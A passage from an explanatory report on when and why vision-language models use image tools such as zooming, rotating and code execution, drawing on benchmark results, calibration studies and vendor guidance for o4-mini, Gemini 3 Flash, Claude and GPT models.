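| Average accuracy | 19.54% | 16.23% |
| Average stated confidence | 84.73% | 97.77% |
| Average share of the five runs that gave the most common answer | 90.82% | 94.75% |
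| Questions with at least one right answer in five runs | 30.16% | 22.93% |

o4-mini's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 65 percentage points, and Claude's by 82. Agreement between runs, which measures confidence without relying on self-reports, also shows that o4-mini was overconfident. It usually repeated its answer, right or wrong, and was wrong in all five runs on about 70% of the questions.

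The paper reports another possible sign of overconfidence in o3, which used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions, meaning it answered without writing any intermediate steps. Vo and colleagues think this is likely due to overconfidence in what it already knew. But o3 may have learned in training to reason very little about questions that look easy, whatever its confidence. The result is also weak evidence about o4-mini, because only 184 of that model's 2,778 answers (about 7%) were in the lowest group for reasoning length.

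The second and third premises therefore hold for o4-mini on this benchmark. They may not hold for images in general, because o4-mini correctly answered every question about the unaltered pictures.

### Warnings, second chances and examples

Trusting the familiar answer too much probably doesn't explain all of o4-mini's errors, because a warning against it helped only slightly. When Vo and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what the image shows, average accuracy rose by 1.87 points and o4-mini's by 2.00. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised the average by 2.70 points, but o4-mini's by only 0.36. The models had no tools in these runs, so they couldn't get a new view of the image under either prompt.

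The opposite change in wording had a larger effect. When the question named the subject, as in "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle", o4-mini's accuracy fell from 20.25% to 13.16%. On the chess pieces, it fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. Since the pictures were the same, this is good evidence that recalling the familiar version interferes with o4-mini's counting.

The researchers also gave o4-mini and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning OpenAI model, two correctly labeled examples before the animal questions: a normal animal with four legs and an altered one with five. In a stronger version, they added that someone had verified the labels. In the strongest, they also warned that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

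| Prompt | o4-mini accuracy | o4-mini bias rate | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.18% | 97.25% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| With two examples | 1.84% | 80.51% | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| With "verified" examples | 2.57% | 77.94% | 23.81% | 72.53% |
| With "verified" examples and a warning | 8.30% | 13.04% | 60.81% | 30.40% |

In some replies, o4-mini questioned whether the labels on the examples were correct. The explicit warning stopped it from giving the usual number of legs in most cases, but it then gave another wrong number 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right on most of the same questions. So o4-mini trusted the familiar answer, and when it stopped doing so, it usually miscounted the legs.

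Asking a model to locate each item before counting may help with some pictures. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, tested open models on the altered flags and animals. Accuracy on flags rose substantially when the prompt asked for the coordinates of every star. Some of that gain probably came from a clearer question, since their least specific prompt asked only for the number of "objects". Counting legs remained difficult. When Vo and colleagues prompted the five models to locate each leg first, average accuracy rose by only 0.67 points, and o4-mini got no answers right.

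### The missing link between confidence and tool use

Nobody has shown that o4-mini skipped its tools because it was confident. Vo and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the API, where it had no tools, and its tool use in ChatGPT. They report only average confidence, so readers cannot tell whether o4-mini used tools more often on the questions it was less sure about.

Another problem is that the model stated its confidence after it had answered, but it has to decide whether to use a tool before then. Having tools may also affect confidence, which is why *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compares a small text model's confidence with and without them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes confidence in an answer from confidence that a tool call is warranted, and notes that one can be too high while the other is too low.

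A better test would record o4-mini's confidence on each question without tools, then check whether it uses tools less often where its confidence is higher. To show that confidence is the cause, researchers would also have to vary it and see whether tool use changes. They could try this by naming the subject in the question. If familiarity discourages checking, o4-mini should use its tools less often when asked about "this Sudoku puzzle" than about "this puzzle". Vo and colleagues ran this comparison only without tools.

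Comparing tasks gives rough evidence on whether overconfidence explains o4-mini's low tool use. On altered illusions, logos and game boards, o4-mini without tools gave the expected wrong answer to 88% to 92% of questions, and in ChatGPT it used tools on only 7% to 27% of questions. On grids, chess pieces and flags, it gave the expected wrong answer less often (51% to 82%) and used tools more often (38% to 47%). So far, this fits the idea that o4-mini checks less when an image looks familiar.

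The animal questions do not fit the pattern. The number of legs on a chicken or a horse is a very familiar fact, and o4-mini gave the usual number 97% of the time, more than on any other task. Yet it used tools on 40% of the animal questions, the second-highest rate among the seven tasks. With so few tasks, one exception this large greatly weakens the pattern. The tasks also differ in other ways that could affect tool use, such as the illusion questions asking for a yes or no while the others ask for a number.

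Small changes in wording can affect how often a model uses a tool. The two Molmo models decide for themselves whether to point, and they did so on 39% of the benchmark's "How many" questions and 63% of its "Count the" questions. Their accuracy was 29% on the "How many" questions and 45% on the "Count the" questions. Vo and colleagues suggest that overconfidence could explain why these models point only about half the time. But they also note that the models were trained to point when a prompt contains certain phrases. This is a simpler explanation for the 24-point difference in pointing, since the wording doesn't change what a model knows about the subject of the question.

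The same may be true of o4-mini, although its tool-use rates for the two wordings are not public. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers some support from the internals of language models, finding that the setup around a request, such as the instructions and tool descriptions, creates a default tendency to call a tool, which the meaning of the request can then suppress. A question that seems to call for a direct answer might therefore suppress tool use however sure the model is. Training can also reduce tool use directly. In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026), a small fixed penalty on tool calls made a model stop zooming altogether.

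### What stated confidence measures

Even if we had a confidence figure for every question, it would be hard to interpret. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how vision-language models arrive at the confidence they state. Their main tests used Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it trained further to improve its calibration. Each model described the image, reasoned about it, answered, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Most of the questions were math problems with diagrams.

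The researchers replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and measured how much its confidence rating changed. The rating barely changed in about 40% of cases for the original model and in 82% to 90% for the version with calibration training. They then hid parts of the model's written work before it gave a rating. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more, but rose again when they hid everything.

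Expressing doubt also had little effect on the models' confidence. After the original model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 78.5% of cases, compared with 49.0% for the other version. Neither model became consistently less confident after expressing doubt.

Standard calibration measures do not detect this problem. A larger model with the same calibration training had an average gap of only about 8 points between confidence and accuracy, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model could achieve this by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking whether it has read a particular image correctly. Likewise, the 85% confidence that o4-mini stated might be its usual rating for counting questions that look easy. The high agreement between its runs shows that its answers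 were stable, but a model could also give stable answers while failing to act on some internal sign of trouble. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) similarly distinguishes stated from internal confidence in two models looking at degraded images.

A single number also hides what the model is unsure about. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which describes the training method that Yang and colleagues tested, has the model rate its reading of the image separately from its reasoning. It combines the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. A rating of 0.3 for the image and 0.9 for the reasoning gives

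2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.45.

Zooming can help mainly with doubts about the image. A separate rating of a model's confidence in its image reading would probably predict when to zoom better than the overall confidence o4-mini gave.

### Whether confidence predicts tool calls in other models

*Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) provides direct evidence that confidence can affect tool use in text models. The experiment gave reasoning models a question and a search or retrieval tool, and interrupted them at the end of their reasoning. It then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let the model continue. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so any difference in tool calls came from that sentence.

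Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the median tool-use rate was 20.6 percentage points higher after the sentence of doubt. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. A confident statement in a model's reasoning can therefore cause it to skip a tool, which makes the fourth premise plausible. But the researchers wrote the statement, and they caution that a model's own confident statements might not have the same effect.

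The added sentences did little to direct tool calls to the right questions. Of the decisions that changed, a median of 42% changed appropriately, either toward the tool on a question the model had failed without it or away from the tool on one it had answered correctly without it. That share would have been only 2 points lower if decisions had changed at random. Without an added sentence, the models called tools more often on questions they failed than on those they got right, but the median difference was only 5.6 points.

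Text models seem to have better information about their limits than their tool calls suggest. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal states of six models to predict which tasks the models would fail without a tool. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every task that needs a tool above every task that doesn't. Yet by default the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could do unaided. A lack of information about their own abilities doesn't explain this overuse, which is the opposite of o4-mini's problem.

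Tool-use rates can also differ widely between models of similar ability. In the chat-log task that Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5, Mistral 3.1 24B scored 0.70 without web search and an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.68. When the models could choose whether to search, Mistral never did and Qwen did 95% of the time. If they had searched only where it helped, Mistral would have searched 51% of the time and Qwen 60%. A difference in how the two models learned to use tools seems at least as likely to explain the gap in their search rates as Mistral being much more confident than Qwen.

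For image tools, the closest evidence comes from *Beacon*, which tests four open visual agents on five benchmarks. The researchers had each agent answer every question five times without tools. They counted a question as easy if at least four answers were right and as hard if at most one was. They then made the tools optional and averaged how often the agent avoided them on easy questions and how often it used them on hard ones. An agent that always or never uses tools scores 50%, and most of the four scored close to that or lower. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that tools seldom let two of these agents solve anything new. At least 93% of the problems that each agent solved with tools were also solved without them, either by the same agent or by a separate model trained without tools.

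If the agents' confidence had matched their accuracy and determined when they used tools, they should have scored well above 50% on *Beacon*'s measure. Since they didn't, either they were confident about questions they usually got wrong, as Vo and colleagues believe o4-mini was, or something other than confidence determined their tool use, or both. *Beacon* didn't measure confidence, so its results are compatible with either explanation.

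## Gemini 3 Flash: zooming unprompted, other operations on request

A model may also skip a tool because its training didn't teach it to use the tool that way by default. The clearest example is Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models. On January 27, 2026, Google released Agentic Vision, which lets the model inspect images with Python. Gemini 3 Flash zoomed in on small details without being asked, but it rotated images or did arithmetic on what it saw only when asked.

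### Think, act, observe

*Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes the tool loop as a cycle of thinking, acting and observing. The model makes a plan, runs Python code that may crop, rotate or draw on the image or do a calculation, then examines the result before answering or starting another round.

Doshi's example of zooming comes from PlanCheckSolver.com, a service that checks building plans against building codes. Whether a plan complies can depend on a small part of a large drawing, such as the edge of a roof. Gemini 3 Flash writes code to crop that part, receives the crop as a new image, and does the same for other sections of the building before it decides whether the plan complies. The service improved its accuracy by 5% when it turned on code execution. Doshi doesn't give the number of plans, the accuracy before the change or the wording of the prompts,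 in which the service may have asked for close inspection.

In another example, a user of the Gemini app asks the model to count the fingers on a hand. The model draws a numbered box around each finger and bases its answer on the boxes. This should stop it from losing count. But the model places the boxes itself, so it won't draw one around a finger it fails to detect.

### A gain without a tool-use rate

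According to Doshi, turning on code execution improves quality by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative gains, so for a model that starts at 60%, a 10% gain could mean a rise to 70% or to 66%.

Google published no tool-use rate with this figure, so we can't tell much from it about how well the model chooses when to call the tool. Suppose the gain is 5 points and comes entirely from questions on which the model ran code. The tool raised accuracy on those questions by 50 points if the model ran code on 10% of the benchmark, but by only 5 points if it ran code on every question, in which case many of the calls were probably unnecessary.

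### What has become automatic since January

Doshi writes that the model is already very good at judging when to zoom in on small details, but that rotation and visual math "currently require an explicit prompt nudge". Google planned to make these operations automatic in later updates.

Its developer guide, Google's *Code execution*, had changed little by the autumn. It lists only Gemini 3 Flash as officially supporting code execution with images, and developers have to enable both the tool and the model's thinking mode. In a note, Google tells them that zooming is automatic but that they should ask explicitly for other tasks, for example with "Rotate this image to make it upright". The code samples around the note use Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose model card is dated September 2, 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

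| Operation | Announcement, January 2026 | Developer guide, September 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming in on small details | Automatic | Automatic |
| Rotating an image | On request | On request |
| Arithmetic on values in an image | On request | On request, as one of the "other tasks" |
| Counting objects with code | Shown for fingers, after a request to count | On request |

The guide may be out of date for newer models. Its Indonesian version, Google's *Eksekusi kode*, mentions Gemini 4 in a passage about combining tools, but its section on images still describes Gemini 3 Flash. Neither version of the guide shows whether Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 4 rotates a sideways page unprompted.

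Google now apparently expects its robotics models to run some calculations in code without being told to. Its guide for these models, *Agentic vision*, includes a sample prompt to find compostable objects and "Zoom and crop the image for a clearer view". Another sample prompt is to read a gauge and calculate how long the value will take to reach its maximum, with no mention of code. Google presents both as examples of code execution, but it doesn't show which steps the model took.

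*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a setting, released on September 1, that developers can turn on to let three newer Flash models choose which parts of a video to watch, at what speed, and whether to use the frames, the sound or the transcript. Without it, the model receives one frame per second by default. The setting cuts token use by up to 88% and raises accuracy by up to 7%. It saves tokens because the model no longer has to process the whole video, whereas zooming in on an image uses tokens on top of the first look. Saving tokens would therefore be a weaker reason for rarely looking closer at long videos than at images.

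### What a missing operation implies

Gemini 3 Flash rotates images when asked, so it has both the tool and the skill. Rotating an image takes about as much code as cropping it, and the model can do both in the same sandbox. If it leaves a sideways receipt as it is, the simpler explanation is that it lacks the habit of rotating images, since Doshi attributes the zooming to training and describes the other operations as behaviors that Google has yet to make automatic. The model might also judge that it can read the receipt without rotating it.

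This account comes from the model's developer, Google, which published no experiment to support it. It also doesn't rule out that confidence affects when the model zooms. Training may have taught the model to zoom when it is unsure of a detail, but not to rotate an image when it is unsure.

Suppose a model reads 100 sideways receipts without rotating any, gets 60 right, and states 60% confidence each time. It would have got 85 right if it had rotated them, but it is still perfectly calibrated on these receipts, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Inferring overconfidence from the lack of rotation would be wrong.

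Researchers could test this by showing a model the same tilted images with and without a request to rotate them, and recording its confidence beforehand. If the model was unsure and still didn't rotate the images, overconfidence could not be the reason. If it was sure and wrong, overconfidence could still be the cause, though the model might also lack the habit of rotating images.

The same distinction may apply to some of o4-mini's results on VLMBias. The most useful operation for the optical illusions is measuring lines or circles, which resembles the visual math that Gemini 3 Flash did only on request. o4-mini called a tool on 7% of those questions, so it may have lacked the habit of measuring. The car logos are harder to explain this way, because they are small details that are natural to zoom in on and OpenAI had trained o4-mini to zoom. The model still used a tool on only 11% of all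 logo questions.

Because a model can have a separate habit for each operation, its tool-use rate on one benchmark also may not predict its rate on another. A model that zooms readily but never rotates images will have a high rate on small print and a low one on sideways pages, even if it is equally confident about both.

### How developers ask for a zoom

Google's main code sample for images uses the prompt "Zoom into the expression pedals and tell me how many pedals are there?", even though zooming is the one operation Google describes as automatic. A developer who tests the feature with this prompt will learn that the model can zoom, but not whether it would have zoomed without being asked.

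In Anthropic's published example, Yasser and Abrams leave more of the decision to the model, advising developers to let Claude decide when and where to zoom. But they also instruct the model to use the tool on "any detail that is too small to read confidently", and the tool's description repeats this. An alternative version of the code instead lists things to examine, such as legends, axis labels and closely spaced values.

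The first instruction depends more on calibration than the second. An overconfident model could follow the first and still never zoom, because it treats every detail as large enough to read. The second requires the model to examine an axis label regardless of its confidence. Yasser and Abrams don't compare the two wordings, so the effect of wording on the tool-use rate is unknown.

The wording about confidence did work on their question about two nearly touching lines. Claude Fable 5 zoomed in when it had the tool, although without it the model usually sounded sure of its wrong answer. So a model that sounds sure without tools may still use them when it has them. This is a reason for caution about o4-mini, because Vo and colleagues measured its confidence only in runs without tools.

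Yasser and Abrams also recommend that developers shrink the image themselves before sending it, state its size in pixels in the prompt, and convert Claude's coordinates back to the original before cropping. Claude chooses coordinates on the image it received, which may be smaller than the original. Without the conversion, the crop can land in the wrong place, and a tool-use rate would still count the call.

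Prompts that help one model may not suit the next. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic tells developers to drop verification instructions written for earlier models because they make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much. The advice concerns checking in general, but an instruction that gets an older model to zoom when it should could plausibly make a newer one zoom too much.

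### Chartography with and without a zoom tool

The best figures on what a zoom tool adds come from Chartography, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI. Professionals who read specialized charts at work wrote the questions, and each question has its own range of acceptable answers. For example, any answer from 100 to 101 centimeters counts as correct for the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart.

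When Surge AI introduced the benchmark, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45% at its highest reasoning setting. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and models often kept an incorrect reading of the chart. Similarly, telling models to double-check their answers had a small effect on VLMBias, and in both cases the model goes over the same view again.

Yasser and Abrams asked two Claude models all 100 questions on July 18, 2026, once with a zoom tool and once without. They estimated the costs a day later from a sample of 30 questions.

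| | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Cost per question without the tool | Cost per question with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29% | 73% | $0.08 | $0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 44% | $0.02 | $0.64 |

The gains of 44 and 31 points are far too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for each is about 12 points. But they may not come from the tool alone, because in the published code only the prompt with the tool tells the model to examine small details. A third run, with the tool but without that instruction, would have shown how often the models zoom unprompted and how much accuracy they lose as a result. Yasser and Abrams don't report how often the models used the tool, but the steep rise in cost suggests that both zoomed often.

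Each additional correct answer cost about $2 with either model ($0.87 / 0.44 for Fable 5 and $0.62 / 0.31 for Sonnet 5). That is cheap for an engineer checking a design, but it may not be for someone processing millions of simple charts. In that case, a low tool-use rate could be a sensible way to save money.

These gains are much larger than the 5 to 10% that Google reports for Gemini 3 Flash across a range of vision benchmarks, but those benchmarks probably include many questions that need no closer look. Chartography consists of difficult charts on which unaided models did badly, so there was more to gain.

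Zooming can't correct every error on these charts. In one task that Surge AI describes, every model found the largest flow into a sector of a diagram but missed three thinner ones beside it. Zooming might well help with that. In another task, the flow in a drainage pipe was below the range plotted on the chart. Engineers use the lowest plotted value in such cases, but most models extended the curve instead. Zooming doesn't reveal this convention, so a model that hasn't learned it would still get the answer wrong.

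Newer models score much higher on the benchmark. Surge AI's leaderboard page, *Chartography*, lists Gemini 4 Argon (model card dated October 13, 2026) at 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 71%. Neither entry mentions image tools. If the models had none, they read these charts about as well as Fable 5 did with a zoom tool in July, and a zoom tool could add at most 29 points to their scores, less than it added for either Claude model.

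## Benchmarks built to require image tools: o3, GPT-5 and later models

A low tool-use rate is easier to interpret on tasks where a first look is unlikely to be enough, and researchers have built several benchmarks from such tasks. When a model with tools gets one of these tasks wrong, it may have called no tool, used one badly (for example, by cropping the wrong region or misreading the crop), or used one that couldn't help, as when a photo is too blurry for enlargement to reveal anything.

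Vo and colleagues attribute o4-mini's skipped tool calls to overconfidence. Overconfidence could also lead a model to rely on a bad crop, which its tool-use rate wouldn't show.

### How often models called tools on VisualToolBench

*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) tests 16 models on VisualToolBench, a set of 1,204 tasks from the data company Scale AI. About half are single questions, and the rest are conversations of two to five turns. The details that matter in the images are small, scattered, rotated or badly lit. In one of Scale's examples, the model has to judge from a picture of a chest operation whether a surgical instrument is in the right place.

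Models have six tools: image processing in Python, a general Python interpreter, a calculator, web search, a web page reader and a lookup for past weather. The tasks never name a tool. In one task, the model is shown a menu and has to find the price of a 14-inch gluten-free pizza with a single topping. The correct answer is $16, which is $13 for the pizza plus $3 for the crust. Gemini 2.5 Pro processed the image and used the calculator, but misread the $13 as $14 and answered $17.

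This response met three of the five grading criteria, worth 8 of 17 points, but failed because a response must meet every criterion that the task's writer marked as critical. Pass rates are therefore low, as the table shows for seven models. The tool-use rates combine the published figures for single questions and conversations.

| Model | Tool-use rate | Total calls | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
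| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99% | 13,429 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 98% | 10,212 | 17.0% |
| o3 | 96% | 16,116 | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 3,366 | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 85% | 5,337 | 11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 535 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97% | 6,538 | 4.7% |

o4-mini's rate of 85% is almost three times its 30% rate on altered pictures in ChatGPT. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues used a system prompt instructing every model to "proactively use the image-processing tools" on small or unclear details and to repeat this until the evidence was clear. The tasks also look harder than counting a chicken's legs, and a web search counts as tool use here. o4-mini's rate of tool use therefore varies with the test conditions. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, called a tool on only a fifth of the tasks under the same instructions.

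Skipped tool calls account for very few of GPT-5's errors. At medium effort, it made no call on about 28 tasks and failed about 1,000. Even if it failed all 28, they would be less than 3% of its failures. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives at most 17%. The share of o4-mini's failures without zooming could be higher, because it may have searched the web on some tasks without enlarging the image. This matters little for GPT-5, which used image processing for 92% of its calls.

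### Many calls and few right answers

o3 made 58% more calls than GPT-5 at medium effort and passed fewer tasks. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 used its tools more efficiently. When they looked inside the calls, they found that GPT-5 performed more image manipulations than o3 in total, because it often put several into one script. At high effort, it once saved six enhanced or cropped versions of a photo of receipts in a single call. So a count of calls is a poor measure of how thoroughly a model examined an image.

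Scale kept a task in the benchmark only if at least two of three models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) failed it during development, which lowers their scores relative to GPT-5's. The totals for tool calls also include many that returned nothing useful. On single questions, 86% of o3's calls ran without an error, but in conversations only 37% did. Every model's success rate fell by more than half between the two settings, so the test software is a more likely cause of the drop than the models.

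Comparing Claude Opus 4.1 with GPT-4.1 shows more clearly how weakly tool calls are linked to results. Claude called a tool on nearly every task and GPT-4.1 on one in five, yet GPT-4.1's pass rate was slightly higher. Guo and colleagues do find that models using tools more often tend to score better, but much of that trend could exist because stronger models happen to use tools more.

Perception errors made up 72% of GPT-5's errors, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 82% of Claude Opus 4.1's. This category covers misidentified objects, overlooked regions and details that the model could not extract. It therefore includes both cases where the model's crop missed the price on a menu and cases where the crop contained the price but the model misread it. Calculation errors made up only 2% to 6%.

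Newer models score much higher. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, Muse Spark 1.1 is first with 44.8%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 29.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 29.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 27.5%. The leaderboard doesn't give tool-use rates for these models, but more frequent tool use can explain hardly any of Claude's improvement, because Opus 4.1 already called tools on 97% of the tasks. Opus 4.6 must have perceived more, reasoned better or made better use of its tool calls.

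### Removing the tools or the encouragement

Guo and colleagues also tested three models without the image tool, without any tools, and with all the tools but a weaker system prompt. The weaker prompt described the model as a helpful assistant with access to tools and gave no advice on using them. Each change lowered GPT-5's pass rate by 11% to 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 2.7% better without any tools.

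It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original score. GPT-5 passed about 17% of the tasks, so it lost most of its score if they are percentage points, or around 2 points if they are shares. Gemini gained either 2.7 points or 0.3 points, and the smaller gain would be only four tasks, which could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues suggest that Gemini saw fewer examples of tool use in training and was hurt by unnecessary calls, but they did not test this.

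The result for the weaker prompt is the most relevant to calibration. GPT-5 did about as badly with tools but no encouragement to use them as it did without tools, as one would expect if it tends to under-use tools when nobody asks for a close look. But the stronger prompt also told models to double-check their observations, which could have helped in other ways. Guo and colleagues report no tool-use rate for the weaker prompt, so GPT-5 may have made fewer calls, or called tools as often but stopped sooner.

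### How much code helps with different operations

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *TIR-Bench*, tested o3 and o4-mini with and without Code Interpreter on 13 kinds of task, 1,215 questions in all. Overall, the tool raised o3's score from 26.9% to 46.0% and o4-mini's from 21.2% to 37.5%. The gain depended heavily on the task, as these eight show:

| Task | What code can do | o3 without tool | o3 with tool | o4-mini without tool | o4-mini with tool |
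|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding odd characters in a field of near-identical ones | Compare pixels | 4.0% | 64.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| Reading rotated text | Turn it upright | 8.3% | 53.3% | 8.3% | 53.3% |
| Finding the angle of a rotated picture | Try each angle | 33.3% | 77.3% | 26.7% | 52.0% |
| Finding a detail in a large picture | Crop and enlarge | 47.5% | 57.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% |
| Solving a jigsaw | Compare the edges of pieces | 10.8% | 16.4% | 8.0% | 11.8% |
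| Spotting differences between pictures | Subtract one from the other | 37.2% | 41.0% | 33.0% | 38.9% |
| Reading an instrument | Crop and enlarge the dial | 17.5% | 21.3% | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| Estimating the share of a picture that an object fills | Count pixels, given an outline | 34.2% | 31.7% | 17.5% | 21.7% |
| All 13 tasks | | 26.9% | 46.0% | 21.2% | 37.5% |

(For the jigsaws and the differences, the score is the overlap between the model's list and the right one, so a partly correct answer earns some credit.)

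Both models gained most on tasks that a short program can make easy, such as by turning an upside-down page upright or comparing blocks of pixels to find an odd character in a crowd. Cropping to find a detail, the most commonly discussed use of image tools, added only 8 to 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.3% on that task without tools, slightly more than o3 with them. A model that reads fine detail well without zooming can skip many zooms and lose little accuracy, but o3's result on rotated text suggests that never rotating an image could reduce accuracy much more. Gemini 3 Flash, which rotates images only when asked, may lose more accuracy by not rotating them than by skipping zooms.

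Some of the small gains have different explanations. Li and colleagues attribute the object-size result to the sandbox's lack of a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects. Code can count the pixels inside an outline but can't easily draw one around a dog in a photograph. Calling the available tool more often would not have fixed this. However, o3's loss was only three of 120 questions, and Grok-4 scored 53.3% without tools, so a model can make a fair estimate without an exact outline.

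When a model reads an instrument, cropping enlarges the dial, but the model must still judge where the pointer falls between two marks. In one example in ChatGPT, o3 cropped the area around a pointer several times, checked its position and correctly settled on 400. Across all 80 questions, however, o3 got only three more right with the tool than without it, and o4-mini got four fewer.

On one jigsaw, o3 used its tools extensively but poorly before it succeeded. It cut the picture into pieces and tried to match them visually, making almost 55 attempts without a usable result. Then it compared the edges of the pieces, which also failed. Finally it wrote a search program, changed how the program sampled the edges, and found the right arrangement after more than 36,000 trials.

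A model may know which operation it needs but not how to carry it out well. Li and colleagues gave models the rotated pictures with three prompts: the question alone, a hint to use the rotation function, and an instruction to try every angle among the answer choices. Most models did best with the instruction, though the hint should have been enough if their only fault was not thinking to check.

Li and colleagues report no tool-use rates for the main test, so it is hard to tell why the gains were small. Code seems well suited to subtracting one picture from another, yet scores on spotting differences rose by only 4 to 6 points. The models may have rarely tried subtraction, or they may have tried it on pictures that didn't line up. The runs with and without the tool also went through different services, OpenAI's own and Microsoft's Azure, which may have affected the scores a little.

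### Cropping in GPT-5 models, searching in Gemini and Claude

A model with several kinds of tool also has to pick the right one. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 209 tasks based on everyday photos, screenshots and diagrams. The tools are web search, image search, a page reader and a code interpreter that can also process images, and every task is meant to need at least two of these kinds. In one task, the model matches a floor in one picture to the same style in others, looks up the product online and works out the cost of covering a room.

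The GPT-5 models relied mostly on the code interpreter, while Gemini and Claude models called web search most often. Cropping was the most common image operation in every model that Su and colleagues examined. These preferences could reflect how each company trained its models, which tasks each model does poorly, or both. A low rate of cropping on such tasks may mean that the model tried another tool first.

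The number of turns with tool calls varied widely too. o4-mini averaged 1.89 per task and got 6.2% right, the lowest score of the 14 models, while GPT-5 averaged 12.67 and got 24.4% right. This difference isn't strong evidence that o4-mini stopped too early, because GPT-4.1 averaged even fewer turns (1.74) and scored 17.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 27.3%, with about half as many turns as GPT-5, while Grok-4 averaged 16.44 turns and scored 14.8%.

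Su and colleagues then removed tools from two of the models:

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.3% | 17.7% |
| Search and page reading only | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Image processing only | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| None | 18.2% | 13.4% |

Image processing added about 2 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score without search and 1 point with it, so the model's preference for searching fits what helped it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, search alone added nothing and image processing added about 4 points, yet Claude models called web search most often. If this result holds up, Claude was choosing the less useful tool, and its overall tool-use rate would not show this error. The evidence is thin, because 4 points on this benchmark is eight tasks.

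A benchmark can also quickly stop requiring tools as models improve. Su and colleagues removed every task that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro, working without them, still reached two-thirds of the score it got with them.

Su and colleagues analyzed the failures of four models, using Gemini 3 Flash to label the errors. In all four, the most common error was misidentifying something in the image. They note that the models could often zoom in on the relevant region but still failed when the photo was blurry or the clue was subtle. Enlarging a blurry photo adds no detail, so in those cases the decision to zoom in was reasonable but the tool was not enough.

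### ActiveVision: code in place of repeated looking

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks, with five items each, that people solve by looking back at a picture repeatedly. Some tasks involve scanning a whole picture, for instance to count separate fields in an aerial photo. Others involve following a line, such as a rope through a tangle, or comparing shapes in different places. A program generates each layout at random, and an image model redraws it as a realistic scene. The shapes have no names and aren't arranged in a grid, so a model can't easily describe the picture once in words and work from the description.

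Three people, working without tools, averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. Their scores suggest that the redrawing did not change the right answers. Of the six models tested without tools, GPT-5.5 did best with 10.6%, or 9 of 85 items, but it got every item wrong on 11 of the 17 tasks. Raising its reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and increased the cost per item almost a hundredfold. None of the models belongs to the newer GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families.

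Without tools, models often fell back on a default answer. On two ActiveVision tasks that ask which parts of a pair of pictures differ, GPT-5.5 answered "none" almost every time at medium effort and above, and missed every real difference. Similarly, o4-mini nearly always answered that the lines or circles in VLMBias's optical illusions were equal. Vo and colleagues attribute such errors to memorized knowledge, but ActiveVision's shapes are random, so there is no familiar version to remember. Models may give "the same" as a safe answer when they can't make out a difference.

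Zhang and colleagues then gave the same items to three models working as coding agents, which can write programs, run them and look at the results. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, and the two Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | Right without tools | Right as a coding agent | Tool calls per item | Cost per item as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 34 | $2.74 |
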